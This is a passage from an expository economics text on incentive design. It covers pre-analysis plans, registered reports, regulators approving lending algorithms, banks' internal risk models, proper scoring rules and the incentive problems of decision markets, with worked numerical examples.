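The best plan can be complicated, and a simpler one sometimes performs almost as well. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with data from an experiment on paying people to press buttons. When the analyst knows that both treatments will produce data, the best plan has a 0.52 probability of detecting an effect, compared with 0.50 for a conventional test. When one treatment has only a 50% chance of producing data and the other 70%, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.26. In that case, the best conventional plan ignores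 the treatment that is less likely to produce data. Kasy and Spiess's model leaves out the work of writing a plan, reviewers who ask for further results, and the researcher's concern for his reputation.

A plan does not have to fix every step. Spiess (2017), in *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, considers a researcher who estimates the average effect of a treatment and may want the estimate to be large. The principal, such as a journal, wants it to be accurate. Spiess shows that it helps to fix the estimate's bias, for instance by requiring that the estimate be right on average. Suppose the researcher wants his estimate τ̂ to be close to some target t, whatever the true effect τ is. If the estimate is unbiased,

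E(τ̂ − t)² = E(τ̂ − τ)² + E(τ − t)²

The researcher cannot change the last term, so he does best by minimising the one before it, which is the error the journal cares about. A fixed budget removes a manager's bias in a similar way in Frankel's model.

Spiess gives the example of a worker who would earn $1,190 after a training programme and $1,080 without it, so the training raises his earnings by $110. A coin toss decides whether he gets the training, so the researcher sees only one of the two figures. A crude but unbiased estimate of the effect is twice his observed earnings, made negative if he was not trained. This gives either $2,380 or −$2,160, which average to $110 but have a standard error of $2,270.

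The researcher can get a much more precise estimate by first subtracting a prediction of the worker's earnings. If he predicts $1,130, the estimate is either $120 or $100, and the standard error is only $10. A poor prediction of $1,000 gives $380 or −$160, which still average $110. He can therefore search as hard as he likes for a good prediction, as long as he doesn't use this worker's own outcome or treatment to make it.

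A plan need only name the algorithm that will make the predictions. It can also leave the search open and specify only how to divide the data among several researchers. Each researcher then looks for patterns in one part and supplies a formula for predicting the rest. The argument depends on random assignment to the treatment. Spiess published the final version in *Econometrica* in 2025.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) applies the idea to decisions as well as findings. It proposes that researchers who advise on policy state, before collecting data, which policies they are considering, what a policy should achieve, and which estimator and decision rule they will use to turn the data into a recommendation.

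### Journals that accept the method before the result

A researcher who has written a plan still has a reason to evade it if journals publish only striking results. *Registered reports*, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, also change the reward. Under the procedure described in *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal guarantees publication whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the agreed methods and discuss the results appropriately. Afterwards, the researchers can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but they may add analyses they hadn't planned. More than 300 journals offer the format, but it remains a small part of publishing. *PLOS One* has published 62 registered report articles since 2020, compared with 2,726 descriptions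 of study protocols since 2021, according to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers were a random sample from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

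The 96% figure is hard to explain without selection. Even if 90% of the hypotheses that psychologists test were true, and studies detected true effects 90% of the time, only about 82% of results would be positive. Either unsuccessful studies go unpublished or researchers adjust their analyses until the results are positive.

It is less clear how much of the gap registration itself causes, because researchers choose the format. They may prefer it for repeating someone else's experiment, or for testing hypotheses they doubt, since an ordinary journal might reject a negative result. *An excess of positive results*, the preprint of the same study, reports that the gap remained nearly as large after excluding direct replications, with positive results in 50% of the remaining registered reports.

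To compare the quality of registered reports and ordinary papers, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers in psychology and neuroscience. Each pair matched one of 29 registered reports with one of 57 ordinary papers on a similar topic. In half of the pairs, the two papers had the same first or corresponding author or came from the same journal. The reviewers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before they knew the study's results. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, registered reports scored much better for the rigour of their methods and analysis and for overall quality. The two kinds of paper did not differ in novelty or creativity, and ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

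This answers the worry that registration makes research dull, at least for those who choose it. It doesn't show that registration improves research, because careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational. In 2022, Brian Nosek and colleagues proposed a randomised trial of registered reports (*NSF Science of Science Proposal*). Such trials are rare in this field. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, found only five randomised experiments among 105 studies.

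Evidence is mixed on whether preregistration without a guarantee of publication lowers the share of positive results. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share in the preregistered group. In 2026, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found a statistically significant but negligible difference in sports science, where more than two thirds of the preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that was missing from the plan. *Study preregistration*, also from 2026, found a large difference in parapsychology, where the data supported 16% of hypotheses in studies on one registry and 46.6% in other studies. That registry's operators review plans thoroughly and post them publicly and irreversibly.

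None of these comparisons removes self-selection, but the pattern fits the models. Kasy and Spiess assume that the principal applies the announced rule to the plan she received. If nobody checks a paper against its plan, the researcher can still choose his method after seeing the data.

### Approving an algorithm from a description of it

A regulator who wants to approve a lender's method for choosing borrowers may be unable to understand it if it is a program that combines hundreds of variables. She could insist on a formula simple enough to read in full, but a simple formula predicts defaults less well.

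Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare this restriction with an alternative in which the regulator sees only a simple description of how a complex program's predictions vary with a few chosen variables. The regulator first decides whether to allow complex programs and which variables the description will cover, then announces what the description has to show, for example how strongly a past default may count against an applicant. The lender then builds the program that suits him best among those that meet her requirement. In the main version of the model, she knows as much about the borrowers as he does, and only the full program is hidden from her.

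The lender obeys the regulator on the variables in the description and does as he likes with everything else. Under a ban on complexity, she controls the whole formula but loses the information it leaves out. Suppose the lender's ideal prediction for an applicant with characteristics x is f(x) and hers is g(x). When the two disagree about the right prediction, she should allow complex programs if

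min E[(f(x) − g(x) − description)²] < min E[(g(x) − simple formula)²]

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the best description misses, and the right side is the part of her own ideal prediction that the best simple formula misses. A ban therefore does worse than a description when their disagreement is easier to summarise than her ideal prediction.

For example, suppose only two things matter, a past default and a credit line secured on the applicant's house. Half of applicants have defaulted before and 30% have a credit line, independently of each other. The regulator and the lender agree that a past default lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. The lender adds 10 points for a credit line. The regulator would add less, or even subtract points, because she worries about a recession. She can follow only one variable. Her losses, in squared percentage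 points, are:

| Policy | Regulator would subtract 5 points for a credit line | Regulator would add 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula using past default only | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Both variables allowed, description covers past default | 47.3 | 3.4 |
| Both variables allowed, description covers the credit line | 0 | 0 |

Past default explains most of the lender's predictions, so a general-purpose summary of his program would describe that variable. This description would be accurate but useless to the regulator, because she and the lender already agree about past defaults. Banning the credit line from the formula would serve her better than this description when their disagreement is large, but worse when it is small. A description that covers the credit line would remove the disagreement entirely. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best description is generally the one that captures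 most of the disagreement, which may be a poor summary of the program as a whole.

They tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The program predicted repayment from 518 variables, and the descriptions covered five. In one application, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in average scores between ethnic minorities and other borrowers. Blattner and colleagues then assumed that the lender would approve everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%:

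| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable formula, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable formula, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex program, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex program, description aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex programs with a description predicted better than either simple formula and treated the groups more equally. In a second application, the regulator cared about predictions in a recession, and the targeted description again worked better for her than a simple formula. This test was more artificial, because the researchers assumed which borrowers would default in a recession.

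Sometimes the two parties agree on how likely each patient or borrower is to have a certain outcome, but care about different groups of people. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those a software vendor used to develop a screening program. With enough data and no limit on complexity, the vendor's program will be right for every kind of patient, and the hospital doesn't need to restrict it. Banning complexity creates a conflict, because a simple formula has to average over patients who differ and will therefore suit the vendor's patients better than the hospital's.

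The regulator must know what she and the lender disagree about before she can choose the right description. If the lender has an aim she hasn't thought of, he can pursue it through the variables that the description leaves out. Blattner and colleagues suggest adding fines for bad results, which don't require her to foresee the lender's aims. But fines come late, and bad results don't reliably show whether the lender chose badly or was unlucky.

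### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank supervisors have approved decision rules on a large scale. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under Basel II, an international agreement that German banks began to follow in 2007, a bank can use standard risk categories or seek approval to use its own models. Once the supervisor approves a model, its estimate of each borrower's probability of default goes into an official formula that determines how much capital the bank needs.

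The bank benefits from a low estimate because the formula then requires less capital. Suppose it has lent companies €100 million, with an average remaining term of two and a half years, and would lose 45% of the amount owed after a default. If the estimated probability of default is 1% a year, the formula requires about €7.4 million of capital. At 0.5%, it requires about €5.6 million, a quarter less.

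Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such estimates with what happened to loans in Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so some were still under the standard approach while others were under the banks' own models. The models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans that banks made under their own models defaulted more often and led to larger losses than loans under the standard approach, yet required less capital.

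The financial crisis began soon after the change, so some unexpected defaults could have been bad luck. But the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues add that underreporting of risk was greater at banks that gained more from it.

A supervisor would find it hard to prove that one model is wrong. By the formula in the NIST handbook, the supervisor would have to observe about 1,600 loans for a year to distinguish a true default rate of 1% from a reported 0.5%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest bank and an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. This assumes that loans default independently, but in a recession many default together, and the bank can blame the recession for the extra defaults.

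The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, later limited how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the limit applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The European Union began phasing in the limit at 50% in January 2025. If a bank had only the loans in the example, and the borrowers had no credit rating, its standard requirement would be €8 million and its minimum under the full limit would be €5.8 million. An estimate of 0.5% would save it slightly less than before. Regulators can apply the limit without proving that any model is dishonest, but it also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are that safe.

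### Passing the test and failing later

A rule may pass because the agent adapted it to the test. Suppose the owner accepts any rule for choosing suppliers that performs significantly better than chance on past orders, with a 5% risk of error. If the manager tries fourteen worthless rules whose results are independent, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

The owner can limit how many rules he submits, or test them on orders he hasn't seen. Spiess's plan divides the data for the same reason. Keeping the test cases secret is not enough if a rule can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run the emissions controls fully only during them.

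A rule proposed in good faith can also fail when later cases differ from the test cases. Suppose one rule picks the right supplier for 95% of routine orders but only 60% of urgent ones, and a second rule does so for 85% of routine orders and 80% of urgent ones. If a tenth of the test orders are urgent, the first rule is right 91.5% of the time and the second 84.5%. If half of next year's orders are urgent, the first will be right only 77.5% of the time and the second 82.5%. The owner can anticipate this by asking for separate results for each kind of order. She can also specify in her approval how far the mix may change before the manager has to submit the rule again.

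Finally, people may falsify the information a rule uses. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, distinguish between a person's natural score and the score he submits, which he can falsify with some expense or effort. They mention families who give false addresses to get their children into better schools, and doctors who escalate patients' treatment to move them up the waiting list for organs. An authority may therefore apply its rule perfectly and still give school places or organs to the wrong people.

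Suppose the manager must accept every supplier with a quality score of at least 60. Natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an accepted supplier gains 2, and inflating a score costs 0.1 per point. Any supplier with a natural score of 40 or more will get in. If the owner raises the threshold to 80, only suppliers with a natural score of at least 60 will find it worthwhile to qualify, so exactly the suppliers she wanted are accepted. But a fifth of all suppliers have to inflate their scores to get in, and an honest supplier with a score of 70 is turned away.

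She could instead remove any gain from faking scores by using a lottery in which the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 50 to 1 at a score of 70. Each extra point in that range is then worth 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, exactly what it costs to fake. But the lottery accepts some suppliers below 60 and rejects some above it, and together these make up 5% of all applicants.

The better rule depends on how much the owner minds the suppliers' wasted effort compared with her own mistakes. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best rule may involve asking applicants for falsified scores. In several leading cases, it relies only on submitted scores and makes some applicants spend effort to qualify. To design such a rule, the owner must know roughly how much effort falsification takes. If inflating a score took half as much effort, suppliers with natural scores of 40 or more could reach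 the threshold of 80, and she would again accept many that she meant to exclude.

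## Scoring rules and decision markets

Bank supervisors had to worry that banks would report convenient estimates of default. A principal who can later observe the outcome can instead pay for accuracy. The owner can ask her manager how likely each supplier is to deliver on time, then pay him by a formula that compares his estimate with whether the supplier did. She doesn't need to know how he arrived at the estimate.

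### Paying for an honest probability

The most obvious formula, paying the manager in proportion to the probability he gave to whatever happened, would lead him to exaggerate every forecast. If he says there is a 70% chance that the parts will arrive on time, she pays him $0.70 if they do and $0.30 if they arrive late. If he believes that forecast, giving it earns him 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = $0.58 on average, but saying 100% would earn him an average of $0.70.

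A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability he believes. The best known is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. One version is

S = 1 − (x − r)²

where r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the parts arrive on time and 0 if they don't. A manager who believes the probability is p expects to earn

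1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

His report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p. If he believes the probability is 70%, he expects 0.79 from reporting 70%, 0.75 from reporting 90% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize his expected payment only by reporting his true beliefs. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 is proper, since the forecaster loses nothing by telling the truth, but it gives him no reason to be accurate. The logarithmic score is strictly proper and pays according to the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual result. He can lose an unlimited amount if he calls something impossible and it then happens.

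Proper rules have a common mathematical form. Let G(p) be the amount an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. A rule is proper if G is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the payment follows a straight line that touches G at the reported probability:

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r) · (x − r)

Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who honestly reports his belief p expects to score G(p) = 1 − p + p². If he reports a different probability, his expected score lies on the line tangent to this curve at the reported probability. At his true belief, that line is below the curve, and the vertical distance between them is what he expects to lose by lying.

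The argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about his average earnings. A forecaster who dislikes risk will move his report towards 50%, because this makes his pay less variable. For example, if his satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay, he will report about 65% when he believes 70%. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) therefore uses rules that are proper for an agent with a given attitude to risk.

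### Paying enough for the expert to investigate

A manager who has made no inquiries can honestly report 50%. To get a better forecast, the owner has to reward the manager enough to investigate. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) measures this incentive as the rise in a forecaster's expected score when he replaces his initial belief with the one he would hold after investigating. He investigates if the rise outweighs the effort.

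Under the quadratic score, the rise in his expected score from making inquiries equals the variance of the beliefs he might end up with. Suppose his belief starts at 50%, and inquiries will move it to 80% or 20% with equal probability. The rise is 0.3² = 0.09. If the inquiries cost him 1, the owner has to multiply the score by at least 11.1. If they would move his belief only to 60% or 40%, the rise is 0.01 and she has to multiply the score by at least 100.

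Li and colleagues look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive when payments can't exceed a fixed maximum. For a forecast of a single quantity, the best G is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the initial belief. If that belief is 50%, the manager predicts success or failure, and earns the maximum if he is right and nothing if he is wrong.

| What inquiries would do to a belief of 50% | Maximum payment needed under the quadratic score | Maximum payment needed under the V-shaped rule |
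|---|---|---|
| Move it to 60% or 40% | 100 | 10 |
| Move it to 80% or 20% | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Settle the question | 4 | 2 |

The payments in the table are for inquiries that cost 1. If inquiries cost c and settle the question only with probability p, otherwise revealing nothing, the V-shaped rule needs a maximum payment of 2c/p. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows that no proper rule can work with a smaller maximum. If inquiries cost 1 and have a one-in-four chance of settling the question, the owner would have to offer a maximum of 8.

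When the initial belief isn't 50%, the owner has to pay more for correctly predicting the less likely result. If suppliers succeed 60% of the time, the owner can pay 1 for a correct prediction of failure and 0.67 for a correct prediction of success. A manager who has learned nothing then earns 0.40 on average whichever result he predicts, so he gains nothing by always predicting success.

The V-shaped rule gives the manager a reason to say whether his belief is above or below the starting point, but not whether it is 65% or 95%. This is a disadvantage for an owner who wants to compare suppliers. She can give him a reason to report the exact figure by adding a small quadratic payment, which only slightly weakens his incentive to investigate.

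She also has to know where the manager's belief starts. If she knows little about what he might find out, the quadratic score is more attractive. Li and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily far from the best rule for a particular case, but is within a constant factor of the best single rule for use across all cases. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic scores are each best for encouraging inquiry in different circumstances. The V shape also isn't always best for a forecaster who learns gradually. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that the rule that gets the most effort from such a forecaster may have to do more than reward a correct guess.

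If the manager forecasts many things at once, his incentive to investigate depends on how the owner combines the scores. Suppose he reports on ten suppliers, one round of inquiries has an independent one-in-ten chance of settling the question about each, and his total pay can't exceed 1. If she averages ten V-shaped scores, inquiries raise his expected pay by only 0.05. If she instead pays him for one forecast, which he chooses after investigating, they raise it by about 0.33, because he has a 65% chance of becoming certain about at least one supplier. Li and colleagues began this work because teachers wanted students to put effort into grading each other's work and the standard scoring rules didn't motivate them. They compare the gain from letting the manager choose with Jackson and Sonnenschein's result on linking decisions.

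None of these rules depends on what the owner will do with the forecast. Under the quadratic score, the manager earns the same from inquiries that move his estimate of a supplier's chance of success from 90% to either 80% or 100% as from inquiries that move it from 50% to either 40% or 60%. If the only alternative supplier succeeds 50% of the time, the second kind of inquiry could change the owner's choice, but the first could not.

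### How a decision market works

Engineers, drivers and former customers usually know something about suppliers, as the manager does, but the owner may not know whom to ask. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to pay them all for forecasts about a decision. In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he dates the proposal to April 1996 and says it combines two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at collecting information and that information is mainly valuable when it informs a particular decision. He calls this a decision market, or "futarchy" when a government or other organisation uses it to govern.

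To choose between suppliers A and B, the owner would proceed as follows:

1. She defines the result she wants, such as delivery of all parts by 1 June, and says how she will check it.
2. She opens a separate market for each supplier. A contract in A's market pays $1 if A gets the order and delivers on time, and nothing if A gets the order and is late.
3. Anyone with relevant knowledge can trade until a set time. If A's contract trades at $0.80, traders think that A would have about an 80% chance of delivering on time if it got the order.
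4. She compares the two prices and gives the order to the supplier with the higher one.
5. On 1 June she pays out on the chosen supplier's contracts. She cancels all trades in the other market and refunds the money.

In an ordinary market, well-informed traders can earn money only if other traders lose it. The owner can instead subsidise the market with a method Hanson also devised. Each trader changes the current forecast, and the owner pays him the score of his new forecast minus the score of the one he replaced. Suppose the forecast for A starts at 50%, one trader raises it to 60% and another then raises it to 80%. If A delivers on time, the quadratic score gives the first trader 0.09 and the second 0.12. If A is late, they owe the owner 0.11 and 0.28. Her total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, so she can't lose more than 0.25 however many people trade, and she doesn't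 pay twice for the same information.

Traders may find it easier to buy and sell contracts than to report probabilities. In a prediction market, which forecasts an event without deciding anything, the two methods are equivalent in theory. They also performed similarly in a laboratory comparison by Jian and Sami, which Wang and Pfeiffer mention in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021).

A market of this kind pays for useful forecasts, however the traders produce them. One trader might build a statistical model of late deliveries, while another counts the lorries outside A's factory. A trader with a poor method will lose money over time and have to improve it or stop trading. The owner therefore rewards good procedures without having to inspect them or know which ones are good. She does have to observe the result, and she learns what the traders believe but not why.

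Even a well-designed market rewards honesty only one trade at a time. A trader who plans to trade again may first mislead the others and then profit by correcting them. Like most of this literature, Chen and colleagues' results are about a trader who considers only what his current forecast will earn.

### When an honest correction earns nothing

Decision markets have a more serious problem, which does not depend on repeated trading. Suppose A trades at 0.80 and B at 0.60. The last trader knows that the true chances are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. If he moves the price of the chosen supplier from r₀ to r₁ and the true chance is q, he expects to earn

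(r₀ − q)² − (r₁ − q)²

If he corrects A to 0.50, the owner chooses B. She cancels the trades in A, and his correction earns nothing. He can do better by leaving A slightly ahead:

| What the trader does | Final prices | Owner's choice | Chance of delivery on time | Trader's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects A honestly | A 0.50, B 0.60 | B | 60% | 0 |
| Lowers A only to 0.61 | A 0.61, B 0.60 | A | 50% | 0.078 |
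| Corrects A and lowers B to 0.49 | A 0.50, B 0.49 | A | 50% | 0.090 |

He earns most by correcting A and lying about B. The owner will cancel the trades in B, so the lie costs him nothing. But it works only if he trades last. Anyone who traded after him could raise B back to 0.60, make the owner choose B, and expect to earn 0.012. If he instead lowers A to 0.61, a later trader earns nothing by making the owner choose B, because B's price is already correct. Adding informed traders would not solve the problem, because each of them would stop before A fell below B.

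Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, proving that when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee a strict incentive for honesty. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. If the owner will certainly not choose an option, the forecast for it will never be tested, so a trader who disagrees with that forecast has no reason to say so.

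Paying a single adviser for accuracy also gives him a reason to make bad recommendations. Suppose the owner follows his recommendation and applies the quadratic score to his forecast for the supplier he recommends. The best supplier delivers on time 70% of the time, so an honest forecast for it earns 0.79 on average. If he instead recommends a supplier that is certain to be late and forecasts a 0% chance of on-time delivery, he earns 1. He earns more by recommending the worse supplier because its result is easier to predict.

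### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose at random while strongly favouring the option with the best forecast. The owner divides each payment by the probability with which she chose that option:

payment = (score of new forecast − score of old forecast) / probability of the choice

Suppose she gives the supplier with the higher price a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. If the trader honestly lowers A from 0.80 to 0.50, she will choose A only 5% of the time, but if she does, she pays him 20 times the usual amount. His expected earnings are 0.05 × 20 × 0.09 = 0.09, compared with 0.078, as before, if he lowers A only to 0.61. Honesty now earns him more because the larger payment exactly offsets the smaller chance of receiving it, so he expects to earn the same as he would if she could test both suppliers.

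Chen and colleagues compare the owner to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which question he will probably choose, they will neglect the others. If he might choose any question, and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to choose, each student's expected grade is the same as if he had graded every question.

In the example, the owner chooses the worse supplier, A, 5% of the time. A is ten percentage points less reliable, so this reduces the average success rate by only half a point. The payments are a bigger difficulty. If she chooses A, the honest trader gains 7.8 when A is late and loses 4.2 when A is on time, although his expected earnings are only 0.09. If A had a 1% chance of being chosen, he could gain 39 or lose 21. As that chance approaches zero, the owner's largest possible loss grows without limit. If she can pay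 at most 10, she has to give A a chance of at least 3.9%.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe a version that uses contracts. If a supplier has a 5% chance of being chosen, a contract on it pays $20 instead of $1 if she chooses that supplier and it delivers on time. She doesn't refund contracts on the suppliers she doesn't choose. A trader who buys a contract can lose only its price, which still corresponds to the probability of success.

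The owner also has to follow the lottery when it picks the worse supplier. If traders expect her to ignore it, they again have an incentive to manipulate the prices. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers. They doubt that anyone would believe the manager's promise to hire the slower one now and then, and they expect that practical decision markets will need a more credible design. The owner had the same problem with the rule about late deliveries, which she wanted to break as soon as it applied.

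### Keeping the choice certain

Some repairs avoid the lottery by making the payment independent of the owner's choice. This is easy when the relevant facts become public whatever she does. Suppose she is deciding whether to buy steel today or wait a month. Next month's price will show what each option would have cost, so she can pay an adviser for the value of his recommendation even if she ignored it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes such a score and treats the other repairs as other ways to get evidence that the advice can't influence.

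When the owner can't observe both results, she can ask traders to forecast evidence she already has, such as the result of testing a sample part. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) assume that she keeps this evidence secret. She pays the traders as soon as trading ends, then combines their forecasts with her evidence and takes the option that looks best.

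Suppose the test is favourable two thirds of the time if the supplier will deliver well and one third of the time if it won't. A trader who thinks the supplier has a chance q of delivering well should forecast a favourable test with probability (1 + q)/3. If he forecasts 0.50, the owner can infer that he thinks q is 0.50. He has no reason to protect A's lead, because the owner will pay him whichever supplier she chooses.

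However, noisy evidence weakens the incentive. Correcting A from 0.80 to 0.50 changes the forecast of the test only from 0.60 to 0.50, so the trader expects to earn 0.01 instead of 0.09. The owner would have to pay nine times as much to motivate the same inquiries. She also needs to know how closely the test is related to the result, or have enough experience to learn it.

If the owner has no evidence of her own, she can give one adviser a share of the profit so that he will tell her what he knows, and ask the others to forecast his evidence. She can also ask two people separately what they observed and pay them for agreeing, using their answers on earlier tasks to penalise those who would agree regardless of the facts. Both methods fail if the participants collude. Wang and Pfeiffer used a computer simulation to test the version in which the owner has her own evidence, and found that learning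 programs performed nearly as well as a statistician with access to everyone's information. They did not test it with human traders.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more forecasters compete by reporting on every option. The owner believes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the best, and each forecaster's score counts against the others'. For example, two forecasters might both know that the true chances are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. If one forecaster claims 0.61 for A, the owner chooses A, and the forecaster expects to lose 0.012 to his rival, who reported 0.50. If he instead claims 0.49 for B, the owner believes his rival's 0.60 and still chooses B, so he expects to lose again without changing her choice. The owner can take the best option every time, but she needs at least two forecasters who know enough to expose each other's mistakes.

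### Paying for a recommendation

If the owner wants only a good choice, she can give the expert a share of the result. For example, a manager who receives 1% of the profit will recommend whichever supplier he thinks will earn her the most. She doesn't have to choose at random or compare forecasts.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation can learn only one other thing from him, the expected value of the option he recommends. If she also rewarded him for accurately forecasting, say, how much the result might vary, he would sometimes recommend an inferior option that was easier to forecast.

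The owner can learn the expected value by selling him shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen supplier delivers on time. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If he recommends B, which he believes has a 60% chance of doing so, he will buy 60 shares. They cost him $18.30 and pay $36 on average, so he expects to earn $17.70. If he recommends A, with a 50% chance, he will buy 50 shares and expect to earn only $12.25. He therefore recommends B, and she can read his estimate from the number of shares he buys.

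The share scheme differs from the quadratic score in the shape of G, the expert's expected earnings as a function of his belief. G must be convex for him to report the probability honestly. For him to recommend the best option, G must also never fall as the option's chance of success rises. The quadratic score's G is equally high at 0% and 100%, which is why the earlier adviser was willing to recommend an option that was certain to fail. Under the share scheme, G rises all the way from 0% to 100%.

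Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the scheme to several experts but let nobody sell shares short. A short seller profits when the project goes badly, so he would want the owner to make a poor choice. The ban rules out much of what traders do in an ordinary market.

A small share of the profit may be enough to get an honest recommendation from an expert who already knows the answer, but it offers little reason to do the work of finding out. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* considers an owner who doesn't know what an expert could discover or how much the work would cost him. She wants to limit how far her earnings can fall short of what she would make if she knew both and could direct him herself. With one expert, her best contract gives him half the profit.

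Suppose the owner would break even without information and could expect a profit of 100 with it. If she offers the expert 10% of the profit and the work costs slightly more than 10, the expert does nothing and she misses a gain of almost 90. If she offers 90% and the work costs nothing, she gives away 90 unnecessarily. With an equal split, she never falls short by more than 50. With n experts, each should receive 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and the owner keeps the same share. With three experts, she keeps a quarter and may fall short by up to 75.

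These generous terms are only for an owner who knows nothing about the cost of information. If she knows that inquiries cost little, she can offer much less. A profit share is expensive, but it directs the expert's effort towards information that could change the decision, which a score for accuracy doesn't. It also exposes him to losses on a bad project, so it isn't suitable for an expert who couldn't cover them.

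### Experts who want a particular choice

So far, the forecasters have cared only about what the owner pays them, but forecasters may also care about which decision the owner makes. A division of a company may exaggerate demand for its own product, and a member of a hiring committee may lie about whether a rival of their preferred candidate would accept an offer. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies how to pay such forecasters.

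In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local forecaster is related to the hall's owner and privately gains 0.05 if she rents it. He believes the chance of rain is 30%. Reporting slightly more than 40% lowers his expected quadratic score by only about 0.01, so he gains by lying.

The mayor can correct this by paying him 0.05 extra whenever she chooses the park. He then gains the same amount from either choice, so he again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule. In general, the payment and the expert's private benefit must add up to a proper score.

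The mayor must know how much the expert stands to gain. If she misjudges it by 0.01, he may lie whenever his belief is within ten percentage points of her threshold. If she quadruples the score, he will lie only when his belief is within five points. Boutilier proves bounds of this kind on the incentive to lie, the size of the lie and the harm to the decision maker. The harm is limited because the expert can profitably change only close decisions, where the mayor has less to lose. She can also concentrate the incentive for honesty near the threshold, where a small lie could change her choice, by making the score more sensitive there.

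Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect what the expert forecasts, just as the mayor's choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains. In a decision market, a trader's private interest adds to the problem of cancelled trades. Other traders may not fully undo a manipulation, although a common defence of markets is that they profit by doing so. If A's friends push its price from 0.50 to 0.80 while B stands at its correct price of 0.60, a trader who knows the truth will again stop at 0.61. He has no reason to correct the price fully, because A would then lose the order and his trades would be cancelled.

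### When the price reflects the reason for the choice

Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price may mislead the owner. She wants to know what would happen if she chose A, but the price reflects what traders expect in the cases where she does choose A, and these can be unusual.

Hanson discusses this in *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Overcoming Bias, using the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Suppose there are two equally likely situations:

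| Situation | Company's value if it keeps him | Company's value if it dismisses him |
|---|---|---|
| He has a good plan | 120 | 100 |
| He has no plan | 40 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 95 |

The traders don't know whether he has a good plan, but the board does and will keep him only if he has one, so the contract conditional on keeping him trades at 120. The contract conditional on dismissing him trades at 90. Someone who knew no more than the traders and followed these prices would keep him, for an average value of 80, although dismissing him would give 95.

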